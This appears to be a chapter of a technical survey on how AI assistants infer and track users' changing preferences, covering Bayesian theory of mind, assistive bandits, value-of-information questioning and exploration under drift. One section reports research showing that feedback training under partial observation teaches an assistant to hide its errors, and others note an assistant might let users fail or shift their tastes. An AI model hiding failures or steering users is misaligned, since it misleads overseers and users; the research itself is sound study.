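| Rewards received | Found the last long reply useful | Found the last long reply useless and is giving them one more try |
| Competence or attention | Compared both replies | Opened whichever was on top |

Each gap changes how strong a pick is as evidence. Suppose the user opens the top reply without looking half the time, and otherwise picks as before. With the long reply on top, a user who prefers short replies now opens the long one 60% of the time, and a user who prefers long replies opens it 90% of the time. A long pick therefore shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, instead of the 4 the assistant assumed. A short pick still shifts them by a factor of 4, because only a user who looked would skip the top reply.

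### Inferring beliefs and desires together

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, treat the attribution of beliefs and desires as a single inference. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, add what the person has perceived, and infer all three from how someone moves through a space. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) sets out the underlying assumptions: people form beliefs by combining what they perceive with what they already know, then choose actions that they expect to get them what they want. An observer who can predict actions from mental states in this way can use Bayes' rule to reason backwards, from actions $A$ in an environment $E$ to mental states $M$:

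$$P(M \mid A, E) \propto P(A \mid M, E)\,P(M \mid E)$$

In the reply example, $M$ could consist of whether the user wants worked steps and whether they think long replies contain them. A user for whom both are true picks the long reply 80% of the time, and any other user picks it 20% of the time.

| Wants steps | Expects them in long replies | At the start | After one short pick | After many short picks |
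|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25% | 8% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 25% | 31% | 33% |
| No | Yes | 25% | 31% | 33% |
| No | No | 25% | 31% | 33% |

The probability that the user wants worked steps never falls below one third, however many times the assistant sees the user pick the short option. Those picks rule out only a user who both wants the steps and knows where to find them.

Now suppose the user reads a long reply that contains worked steps, and the assistant knows this. The assistant is no longer uncertain about the user's belief, so the user's next pick is much stronger evidence of what they want. A short pick lowers the probability that they want the steps from 33% to 11%, and a long pick raises it to 67%. An assistant that records what a user has seen can therefore learn more from this one pick than from any number of earlier ones.

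Adults seem to reason in roughly this way. *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences* summarises earlier work in which adults inferred a person's beliefs and desires together from the path the person took, and the Bayesian model explained their judgements well. *AutoToM* (2025) presents a system that proposes which mental states are relevant to a question, runs the inference and adjusts its proposal, so a researcher need not build the model by hand. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses the same backward inference to update probabilities for a person's goal and belief after each action.

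All of these methods need an assumption about how well people choose. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) calls it the principle of rationality: people act to get what they want, given what they believe. Without it, any action has infinitely many possible explanations.

### When the partner may also choose badly

People do not always act in their own interest, so an agent might try to infer a person's preferences and their departures from rationality together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't settle both. Their argument starts from generous premises. The observer knows the environment and knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. The person has a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner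 $f$, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and biases. An explanation fits the person's behaviour $\pi$ if

$$f(R) = \pi$$

For any reward function at all, some planner makes this true. The simplest is a planner that ignores the rewards and produces $\pi$ regardless.

Consider a user who always picks short replies on a phone and long ones at a desk. Three explanations fit perfectly:

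- The user wants exactly what they pick each time, and chooses well.
- The user wants the opposite each time, and always makes the worst choice.
- The user has no preference and picks out of habit.

All three explanations predict the same picks, so an assistant that only has to guess the next pick can use any of them. To improve on the user's choices, it has to know which one is right, because it should copy the picks under the first and reverse them under the second, while under the third it makes no difference what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the agent follows, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which it would incur at least half of the largest possible loss.

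An obvious reply is that the second and third explanations are contrived, and that the agent should prefer the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes an explanation out, and reason as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits yields the behaviour once the planner is applied to the rewards, which takes one short instruction. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
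2. A short program can turn the behaviour into each of the three explanations above, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. All three are therefore close to the minimum.
3. Reversing both the rewards and the planner of any explanation adds almost nothing to its length. The true account of a person is thus about as simple as one in which they want the opposite of everything they want.
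4. A sensible account of a person has to include details that the behaviour doesn't supply, such as which choices count as mistakes and how serious they are. It is therefore probably more complex than the three above.

The first three steps assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is a single character. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and even within one person when the order of questions changes. But the third step alone refutes the reply, because an agent that can't distinguish someone's preferences from their exact opposites can't safely act on either. Counting running time as part of complexity doesn't solve this problem. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex excludes the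 three explanations above but allows mixtures of them.

The agent needs an assumption that it can't get from behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. The 80% and 20% figures in the reply example depend on one such assumption, that people usually pick what they prefer. This fails when mistakes are systematic, as with a user who always opens the top reply. A weaker assumption is that people have particular known biases, such as short-sighted planning, whose strength the agent can estimate along with the preferences. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. Asking the user doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and to use it the agent has to assume that people usually report their wants accurately.

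Looking at how a person reaches a decision could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely holding would beat, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and be judging his hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be judging his hand by his manner. These motives are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, its code might show whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, provided the observer knew what the variables stood for. For a human Alice, the observer would have to work out what her brain states stand for.

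The same ambiguity arises when a user's choices change over time. If the choices become erratic in the evening, the user's taste may be changing, or tiredness may be making them choose badly. An assistant that assumes the planner stays the same will attribute the whole change to taste.

### Helping someone who is still finding out the payoffs

In the next case, the person chooses sensibly, but the agent never sees the resulting rewards. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who repeatedly chooses among several options without knowing in advance how good each one is. In each round, the person requests an option, the agent delivers that option or a different one, and the person receives a reward. The aim is to minimise regret, the total reward lost compared with delivering the best option every time.

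A person who already knows what they like is easy to help. If they request the best option more often than any other, the helper can deliver whichever option they have requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the interaction lasts. For a user who requests their preferred length 80% of the time, the limit is five wrong replies. When nobody knows the payoffs at the start, regret under any strategy grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it has no fixed limit.

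The same rule can fail badly with a person who is learning. Suppose short replies are always decent, while long ones are better on average but vary. The first long reply the user receives happens to be poor, so they request short ones from then on. The helper sees one request for a long reply and a growing number for short ones, so it switches to short replies permanently.

The helper can solve this problem if the person most often requests the option that has served them best so far. The helper keeps retrying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise delivers the most requested one. Eventually the person gets an accurate impression of every option and requests the best one most often, and the share of wrong deliveries falls to zero.

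To do as well as possible, the helper also needs to find out what rewards the person received. This is easy when every reward is either 1 or 0 and the person follows a crude strategy called "win-stay, lose-shift", requesting the same option again after a 1 and a random different one after a 0. Without a helper, someone using this strategy never settles on the best option, because they switch after any 0. But the helper knows which option it last delivered, so it can infer the reward from whether the person requests that option again. It can then apply the best known strategy for the problem as if it had seen the rewards itself.

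Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people who chose among four options over 50 rounds. They trained helpers either on the person's actual strategy or on the false assumption that the person already knew the payoffs. The table shows how much each helper changed total reward compared with no help.

| How the person chooses | Helper trained on that strategy | Helper assumes the person knows the payoffs |
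|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Best option so far, with 10% random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Favours options that might turn out very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gittins index, close to optimal alone | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right helper, win-stay, lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, about half its level without help and close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. The near-optimal person had almost nothing to gain from help and did slightly worse with it, because the helper's training was imperfect. A helper that carried out every request would have avoided this loss.

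A person who performs better alone can be harder to assist because careful choices may reveal less about individual rewards. A sensible person doesn't abandon a good option after one disappointment, so the helper can't tell from the next request that the disappointment happened. Deliberate randomness, a reasonable way to explore alone, hides even more. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can be right most of the time only if the requests carry a minimum amount of information about which option is best. With four options and an error rate of at most 10%, the minimum is 0.8 of the 2 bits needed to identify the best option with certainty. Across the strategies they simulated, those whose first five requests carried more of this information tended to have lower regret with help ($r = -0.82$).

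The advantage of win-stay, lose-shift depends on the helper being able to override requests. It shrinks when the person's picks take effect, because switching away after every failure then lowers their reward. The payoffs stay fixed, so the model covers learning but not drift. No real people took part, and their strategies are unknown. This matters because a helper trained on the wrong strategy often did harm. Chan and colleagues found one partial exception, the helper trained on the second strategy in the table, which improved results for all four of the less capable strategies.

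In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) let the helper see the type of each reward but not how much the person valued it. Their simulated person was too wary of risk, and the helper knew the form and strength of this bias and tried to correct for it. When the risky option was better, help raised the average return only from 82.0 to 84.1, compared with 100.4 for an unbiased player, and the gain was not statistically significant ($p = 0.058$). When the safe option was better, help lowered the return slightly, because the person's caution already favored that option.

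### When a partner's uncertainty is useful

A partner's uncertainty makes the helper's task harder in the assistive bandit. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) show that uncertainty can also make preferences easier to infer. They study a person who makes yes-or-no decisions without being sure which answer is right, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Everyone agrees that correct decisions are better than mistakes, but people differ in how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other. Laidlaw and Russell use inverse decision theory to infer this weighting from the person's decisions.

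Applied to the reply example, suppose a preview lets the user estimate the probability $q$ that the short reply leaves out something they need. Reading a long reply unnecessarily costs them $c$, and missing something costs $1-c$. The expected cost is $(1-q)c$ for the long reply and $q(1-c)$ for the short one, so the user should pick the long reply whenever

$$q \ge c$$

If a user picks short at $q = 0.2$ and long at $q = 0.3$, then $c$ lies between 0.2 and 0.3. If the previews always made the right answer obvious, $q$ would always be 0 or 1. Users who hate long replies would then make the same picks as users who hardly mind them, and the agent could not tell them apart, however much data it had.

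The method works best when many decisions fall close to the person's threshold. To estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to see

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how often $q$ falls near $c$. If $q$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, an estimate within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 74 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

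Their method also works for some kinds of poor decision-making. If a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, and the observer knows this, the same number of decisions is enough. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, identification is still possible under a further technical condition, but the number needed grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell make two normative assumptions, that people prefer correct decisions to mistakes and that they make the best decision they can with the information they use.

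A person's uncertainty can help or hinder the agent, depending mainly on whether the agent can reconstruct it. Inverse decision theory assumes that the observer has the same evidence as the person and knows what it implies, so a long pick at $q = 0.3$ shows that $c$ is at most 0.3. If the assistant knows only that the user put $q$ between 0.3 and 0.9, the same pick shows only that $c$ is at most 0.9. In the assistive bandit, the helper is in this weaker position because the person's estimates come from rewards it never saw. An assistant may therefore be able to make precise inferences when the user decides from a preview they both see, but not when the user decides from private experience of earlier replies.

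The method also requires a consistent threshold. A user who picks against their preference a fifth of the time will eventually make picks that no single value of $c$ fits. With consistent users, though, the method could help detect drift. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating $c$ separately for patients with and without insurance, to check whether a doctor applies the same standard to both. An assistant could do the same for a user's decisions before and after a certain date, but it would need about 74 decisions from each period.

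### When the partner cannot see what the agent did

Developers often train assistants on people's judgements of their work, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The person giving the feedback may see only part of that work, especially when the assistant runs software or searches the web in the background. In the model that Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, the person uses limited observations to form a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the outcome that seems better on average under that belief. Standard training treats these judgements as if the person had seen everything, so it rewards whatever looks best to them.

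Suppose an assistant tries to install a program and fails. A failure with a visible error message is worth −2 to the user, a hidden failure is worth −6 because they will discover it later, and no attempt is worth 0. When the log shows no error message, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If they put the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, they value that log at −1.2, which is better than the −2 for a visible error. The assistant then learns in training to hide its errors. The incentive disappears only if the user puts that chance above one third.

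Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. If silence normally means success but the user suspects that the assistant skipped the job, training rewards the assistant for printing a long log that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this problem overjustification and the earlier one deceptive inflation. They prove that if what the person sees is fully determined by what happened, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these problems relative to a truly optimal policy.

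An agent can remove some of the error by modelling what the user could see, but this may leave an ambiguity that no amount of feedback resolves. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the user considers both settings equally likely, the agent can learn only the average value of the two outcomes from their judgements. If that average is 4, the two values could be 4 and 4, or 10 and −2. An agent that settles on the wrong pair may conclude that the user likes hidden errors.

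In four simulated tests, standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the person's limited view found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback left an ambiguity in that test too. The second method also had access to the simulated person's exact beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in those beliefs do little harm, but only when the feedback leaves no ambiguity.

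Their model assumes that a person's rewards are fixed and that the person carries nothing over from one judgement to the next. But what real users know about the assistant can change. A user who learns that a silent log may hide a failure will start to rate silent logs lower, even though they still want the same thing. An agent that ignores what the user can see would mistake the lower ratings for drift in the user's preferences.

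### Advice whose reliability changes

An agent may also get advice from someone whose competence it can't observe. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) adds the adviser's reliability to the hidden state, so the agent updates its beliefs about the task and the adviser together. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that a user prefers short replies, but the user's colleague says the user prefers long ones. The assistant thinks it equally likely that the colleague is right 90% of the time or is guessing. Because the advice is surprising, the assistant becomes less confident in both its own view and the colleague. Its belief that the user prefers short replies falls from 70% to 50%, and its belief that the colleague is reliable falls from 50% to about 40%.

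Asmar and Kochenderfer represent an adviser's reliability with a number $\lambda$. If $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ in state $s$, the adviser recommends $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda Q(s,a)}$. For three actions worth 5, 4 and 3, an adviser with $\lambda = 0$ recommends each a third of the time, and one with $\lambda = 1$ recommends the best action 67% of the time. Their agent considers five possible values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 10. It can also assume a 5% chance per step that the adviser has switched to a different $\lambda$. This is the hazard rate from the earlier examples, applied to competence.

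The main test was a simulated chase in which the agent has to find and tag a moving target. Without advice, its average score was −10.7. With a poor adviser ($\lambda = 1$), an agent that always followed the advice scored −13.7, while one that inferred the adviser's reliability scored −8.0, as good as an agent given the true value from the start. With a good adviser ($\lambda = 5$), the inferring agent scored −2.8. When the adviser's reliability changed during the test, an agent that allowed for such changes adapted faster than one that assumed a fixed reliability.

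Allowing for switches hurts performance when the adviser doesn't change. In a version where asking for advice carried a penalty, an agent that assumed fixed reliability soon identified a random adviser, asked on average 0.33 times per chase, and scored −11.3. The agent that allowed for switches kept allowing for the possibility that the adviser had improved, so it asked 5.75 times and scored −12.6. Both did worse than an agent that never asked. Asmar and Kochenderfer note that real changes in reliability often follow identifiable events, such as a new operator or a change of equipment, and suggest tying the chance of a switch to those events.

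The agent also did well with an adviser that didn't fit its model, a simple rule that gave directions only when the target was near certain walls. But every adviser in these tests shared the agent's goal. In the betting game, some of the human advisers gained by misleading the player. An adviser who always recommends the worst action is as informative as one who always recommends the best, since the agent could learn what to avoid. But none of the five values of $\lambda$ describes such an adviser. The closest is zero, so the agent would treat the advice as random and ignore it.

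## When to act, ask or hold back

An agent that is unsure about its partner can sometimes ask. For example, after ten short picks and then two long ones, the assistant's switching model, with a hazard rate of 0.05, gives a 0.44 chance that the user will prefer a short reply on the next turn and a 0.56 chance that they will prefer a long one. If a match is worth 1 and a mismatch 0, putting the long reply on top has an expected value of 0.56. A truthful answer to "short or long?" would guarantee a match, so asking is worthwhile on that turn alone if the burden of the interruption on the user is less than 0.44.

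If the assistant were 99% sure that the user preferred long replies, the same question would be worth only 0.01, so the assistant can't decide whether to ask from its best guess alone. After the same twelve picks, the assistant with the fixed-partner model still puts the odds at 65,536 to 1 in favour of short replies. It therefore values a question at about 0.000015, which is too little to justify asking in any realistic case.

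The best action can differ from the one that suits the most likely state. Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy a folder, and the assistant is 95% sure the user no longer needs the old drafts. If deleting them has a value of 1 when the assistant is right and −100 when it is wrong, the expected value is −4.05, so the assistant should leave the drafts alone unless it can find out more.

A question is only worth asking if the answer could change what the agent does. If users' answers are only as reliable as their picks, which are right 80% of the time, asking the first user is worth 0.24 instead of 0.44. Once the assistant is more than 80% sure of a preference, an answer this unreliable is worth nothing for that turn, because the assistant would make the same choice whatever the user said.

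*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into language-model assistants. Its system, REVOIR, lists possible intentions behind a request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates answers to a candidate question, estimates how much better it could act after each one, and asks only if the gain outweighs the burden of asking. A common alternative is to ask whatever reduces uncertainty most, but this can favour questions that make no difference to the task. In simulated household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

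### How long an answer lasts

The figure of 0.44 counts only the next turn, but the assistant can use the answer on later turns too. Its value then falls as the user has more chances to switch. With a hazard rate of $h$, the probability that an answer describes the user $n$ turns later is

$$\tfrac12\left[1+(1-2h)^n\right]$$

At $h = 0.05$ this is 0.80 after 5 turns, 0.67 after 10 and 0.56 after 20.

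Suppose for now that the assistant sees no picks between questions. It last asked ten turns ago, and twenty turns remain. The value of asking again is the gain on the next turn multiplied by the number of turns' worth of use the assistant gets from the new answer before it goes stale. With $r = 1-2h$,

$$\text{value} = \frac{1-r^{10}}{2}\times\frac{1-r^{20}}{1-r}$$

| Hazard rate | Gain on the next turn | Turns' worth of use | Value of asking again |
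|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 19.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 16.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Asking a user the same question again is most useful when the user changes at a moderate rate. A very stable user's old answer is almost certainly still right. If the user changes very often, the old answer is useless, but the new one soon will be too.

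To find how often to ask in a long interaction, add up the expected payoffs over the $N$ turns between questions, subtract the cost $c$ of one question, and divide by $N$:

$$A(N) = \frac12 + \frac1N\left[\frac{1-(1-2h)^N}{4h} - c\right]$$

If asking a question is as bad as one mismatch ($c = 1$), the best interval between questions is 46 turns at a hazard rate of 0.001, 16 turns at 0.01, 8 at 0.05 and 6 at 0.10. At hazard rates of 0.25 or more, asking is never worthwhile, because the benefit of an answer can't exceed $1/(4h)$ however long the assistant uses it. But if a question is less than half as bad as a mismatch ($c < 0.5$), asking before every reply beats guessing even when the preference is a coin flip each turn.

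*When and what to learn in a changing world* (Barilla, 2025) proves a more general result for a state that switches between two values. The agent chooses when to gather information and how much. Each time it does, it loses a fixed amount of utility plus an amount that depends on how much certainty it gains. Under the best policy, the agent eventually either stops gathering information or gathers it at regular intervals. Greater volatility can make those intervals shorter or longer.

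A similar pattern holds for a quantity that varies continuously around an average. Davies (2026), in *Persistence, patience and costly information acquisition*, models a quantity that keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its value from one period to the next and receives a random shock. He concludes that an agent should gather information most intensively when persistence is intermediate. However, greater persistence always leaves his agent worse off, while in the reply example a more stable user is easier to serve. The results differ because Davies holds the size of the shocks fixed, so a more persistent quantity also varies more widely around its average, whereas a user with a low hazard rate just changes less often.

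The exact timing of questions matters little in the reply example. At a hazard rate of 0.05 and a cost of 1, asking every eight turns gives an average payoff of 0.731, every ten turns 0.726 and every five turns 0.710. This may help explain a result in *Tracking a fluctuating environment* (Shettleworth, Krebs and colleagues, 1988), in which pigeons chose between a feeding site that fluctuated between high and low reward and a stable one that was intermediate. The pigeons didn't check the fluctuating site as the optimal model predicted, but their payoffs were close to the optimum.

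Most assistants see some evidence between questions, so a fixed schedule is a poor guide to when to ask. A steady run of short picks keeps the assistant's forecast at about 0.93, so a question is worth only 0.07 for the next turn, however long ago it last asked. Two surprising picks raise the question's value to 0.44. The assistant should therefore ask when its belief has moved close enough to even odds. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives a related result for an agent that incurs a penalty each time it checks whether a two-state system has reached a target state. Under reasonable conditions, the agent should check rarely while its belief is far from the target and more often as its belief gets closer.

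When a Kalman filter tracks word counts, a surprising count doesn't affect when to ask, because it doesn't change the filter's uncertainty. *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems* (2017) shows that for one class of problems where each observation carries a penalty, it is optimal to observe only when the variance reaches a threshold. Davies (2024), in *Learning about a changing state*, finds that an agent tracking a random walk should wait until its uncertainty passes a threshold and then gather information at every opportunity. The more weight the agent gives to later turns, the more information it should gather.

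### Exploring when the partner drifts

An assistant can also learn by trying an option. Suppose it can write in several styles, and the user gives each reply a noisy rating. The style with the highest estimated value is the safest choice, but the user may now prefer another. In *Not all uncertainty is alike*, Piray (2026) asks how much extra credit an option should get for the information that trying it would provide. In his model, each option's true value drifts with volatility $v$, the ratings have stochasticity $s$, and a Kalman filter estimates each value, with mean $m$ and variance $P$.

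Piray prices each option separately with a thought experiment that the statistician John Gittins introduced. An agent has a single option. Each turn it can either try the option again, collecting the reward and updating its estimate, or retire permanently on a fixed salary. The option's Gittins index is the salary at which retiring immediately is just as good as carrying on. Adding 1 to the option's value and 1 to the salary doesn't change when the agent should retire, so the index splits into two parts:

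$$\lambda = m + B(P, s, v, \gamma)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight on next turn's reward relative to this turn's. The exploration bonus $B$ is the value of being able to learn about the option and retire if the results are poor. Piray proves that, for a given $P$, the bonus never increases with stochasticity or decreases with volatility.

The proof for stochasticity uses a coupling argument, which compares two situations by building one out of the other. If two agents try the same option and one gets noisier ratings, the agent with cleaner ratings could add random noise to them and then copy any strategy available to the other agent. It can therefore do at least as well, so extra noise can't raise the bonus.

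The proof for volatility uses convexity. The agent keeps the option after good news and retires after bad news, so it gains more from good news than it loses from bad. Anything that spreads out its possible next estimates therefore raises the option's value. Volatility spreads them out because a larger change since the last rating leaves more to find out. It also renews the agent's uncertainty after every rating, so later ratings stay informative.

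A simplified case shows the size of these effects. Suppose the option's estimate and the salary are both 0, and the agent may try the option once before choosing permanently between the option and the salary. Its expected gain per turn is then about 0.4 times the standard deviation of its next estimate, and that standard deviation is $(P+v)/\sqrt{P+v+s}$. With $P=4$, $v=1$ and $s=4$, the gain is 0.66. Raising the volatility $v$ to 4 increases it to 0.92, while raising the stochasticity $s$ to 16 instead reduces it to 0.44.

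Many standard methods explore whatever they are uncertain about, regardless of the cause. In simulations with four options and 200 turns, Piray compared two of them, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling, with a simple formula he derived for the exploration bonus. When the options differed mainly in noise, the formula had a regret of 74, while upper confidence bounds had 100 and Thompson sampling had 105. Both standard methods did worse than an agent that never explored, which had a regret of 85.

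The proofs assume that volatility and stochasticity are known. In a further simulation, an agent that could not recognise noise tried noisy options 2.6 times as often as one that estimated both quantities. The proof for noise also assumes that the agents being compared are equally uncertain, but over time noisy ratings leave an agent more uncertain, which raises the bonus again.

Picking the option with the highest Gittins index is optimal only if the other options stay the same while they are not in use, but a user's opinion of a style can change while the assistant is using a different one. Finding the best policy is then intractable in general, although Piray's formula did about as well as the exact optimum in the six two-option cases he tested.

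Piray's result seems to conflict with the re-asking example, where high volatility eventually made questions less worthwhile, because the two models assume different things about what happens after a change. In a random walk, today's value is the best forecast for every future turn, so what is learned now stays relevant on average, and more volatility means larger differences to discover. In the two-state re-asking example, a preference that flips easily soon flips back, and the size of the possible gain is fixed. The models agree while switches are rare. In the re-asking example, raising the hazard rate from 0.001 to 0.05 makes asking again more valuable, but raising it further reduces that value.

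Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, call the missing factor information durability. In their example, a player chooses each turn between a coin that pays a dollar 99% of the time and a second coin that either always pays a dollar or never does. After every turn, the second coin has a 99% chance of being replaced. One toss shows whether it pays, but it will probably be replaced before the player can use that information. The best strategy is to always toss the first coin, which earns 99 cents a turn on average. Thompson sampling keeps trying the second coin and earns at most 75 cents a turn on average.

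If a user's tastes drift without returning, an assistant should explore more as those tastes become more volatile. If the user flips between two moods every few turns, the assistant should eventually stop asking and use a sensible default. Piray leaves open the case of abrupt change-points.

### Holding back when help wears out

An assistant that knows the right answer may still do better to keep quiet. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models a person who makes a series of decisions while an assistant chooses whether to give advice. The advice is always right, but the person may ignore it. Without help, the person is always correct in familiar situations and correct 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones.

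The assistant sees the situation and whether each decision was correct. It can't see the person's engagement $\theta$, which is the probability that they will follow its advice, or whether they actually followed it on a given turn. Engagement changes according to how useful the advice turned out to be:

| Advice | Outcome | Engagement on the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Correct, and would have been correct anyway | Falls to $\theta(1-\eta)$ |
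| Given | Correct only because the person followed it | Rises to $\theta+(1-\theta)\eta$ |
| Given | Incorrect, because the person ignored it | Rises to $\theta+(1-\theta)\eta$ |
| Withheld | Correct | Stays the same |
| Withheld | Incorrect | Rises to $\theta+(1-\theta)\eta$ |

With $\eta = 0.3$, five pieces of needless advice in familiar situations reduce engagement from 1 to 0.17. If an unfamiliar situation then comes up, the person has a 42% chance of getting it right with the assistant's help. If the assistant had kept quiet until then, the person would have followed its advice and been certain to get it right.

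The assistant has to infer engagement from the person's decisions. Suppose it thinks $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9, and it gives advice in an unfamiliar situation. If the person decides correctly, the probability that engagement is high rises only to 68%, since they might have been right without help. If they make a mistake, the probability that engagement is low rises to 89%, because mistakes happen only when the person ignores the advice. In familiar situations the person is always correct, so the assistant learns nothing about engagement from their decisions.

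Steyvers and Mayer treat this as a POMDP whose only reward is for correct decisions. They divide engagement into 20 levels and have the assistant search a limited number of steps ahead. For each action, it considers the possible outcomes, updates its belief after each one, and adds up the discounted rewards. They don't need a separate penalty for excessive advice, because the assistant already accounts for the mistakes the person will make later if they stop listening.

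In an illustrative run of 100 decisions, the situation alternated between familiar and unfamiliar every 20 steps. The person was correct 91% of the time with the planning assistant, which stayed quiet in familiar situations, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. The planning assistant's advantage over constant advice was smaller in the wider set of simulations, at 86.6% to 83.6% with the default settings. The advantage disappeared when the person was correct only 80% of the time in familiar situations, because advice was then useful often enough that always giving it was the best policy.

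No real people took part, and Steyvers and Mayer have not yet tested the model's assumptions about behaviour. Among these are that people can tell whether they would have been correct without the advice, and that any mistake makes them more willing to listen. The second assumption could give an assistant a reason to let someone fail to regain their attention. Some people might instead give up on the assistant permanently, which the model doesn't allow.

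### Hedging and reversible actions

When a belief is close to even odds, the agent may have a third option that suits either preference. The assistant could give a short answer first, with the details folded underneath. If this reply is worth 0.8 to either type of user, it is the best choice whenever the probability of each preference is between 0.2 and 0.8. For the user whose preferences have probabilities of 0.44 and 0.56, its expected value is 0.8, compared with 0.56 for the long reply.

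A good hedge also reduces the need for questions. Asking this user is now worth 0.20 on the next turn instead of 0.44, and only 0.02 if answers are as unreliable as picks. The reduction is larger over many turns. For an assistant that faces a hazard rate of 0.05 and sees no picks, the hedge lowers the highest penalty at which a question is still worth asking from 5 to about 0.55, because after five turns the answer is too unreliable to beat the hedge.

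The assistant may still learn from the hedge if it can see whether the user unfolds the details. Otherwise it may never learn what they prefer. Barilla describes a similar learning trap in investment. Investors who start out knowing little buy only a safe asset and never find information worth gathering, while those who start out well informed keep their knowledge up to date and earn higher returns.

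Reversible actions limit the harm from a mistake. In the folder example, the assistant could move the drafts to an archive. Suppose this is worth 0.9, less 1 if the user has to ask for them back. With a 5% chance of that, archiving is worth 0.85 on average, compared with −4.05 for deleting the drafts and 0 for leaving them. Having the option to archive also makes asking first much less valuable. If the assistant could only delete the drafts or leave them, a perfect answer would add 0.95. If it could also archive them, the answer would add only 0.10.

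The same reasoning applies to replies. If the user in the 0.44/0.56 example can swap a wrong reply for the right one at a loss of 0.25, acting immediately has an expected loss of $0.44 \times 0.25 = 0.11$, so the assistant should ask first only if the loss from asking is smaller. A correction also gives the assistant the same information as an answer to its question, and the user has to make one only when the assistant is wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include this possibility in REVOIR. When simulated users could easily correct an answer to an ambiguous question, the system calculated that asking first often brought no benefit.

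This depends on users correcting the assistant when it is wrong. If only half of them do and the rest put up with the wrong reply, the expected loss from acting rises from 0.11 to 0.275. The assistant might also take the silence of those who don't correct it as approval.

The main objection to asking is that questions take effort to answer, and frequent ones may annoy people. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Value of Information* that many systems ask whenever their confidence falls below a threshold, which developers have to tune for each task. Their rule instead weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, it matched the best hand-tuned alternatives or beat them, by up to 1.36 points of utility when questions demanded a lot of effort.

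Such rules work only as well as their estimate of how much a question burdens the user, and that burden may change. A user who has just answered three needless questions may find a fourth more annoying and answer it carelessly, so the assistant learns less from it. An assistant could treat patience as another hidden state, as Steyvers and Mayer treat engagement, but it would have to infer how annoyed the user is without asking.

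## When the agent's own actions change the partner

In the examples so far, the user's tastes have changed for reasons unrelated to the agent. Now suppose the order of the replies slowly changes what the user likes. On each turn, a user who prefers the length of the bottom reply has a 20% chance of switching to the length of the top one, and a user who already prefers the length of the top reply has a 5% chance of switching away from it. If the assistant always puts the long reply on top, the user will eventually prefer long replies 80% of the time, but the same user would eventually prefer short replies 80% of the time if the assistant always put the short reply on top.

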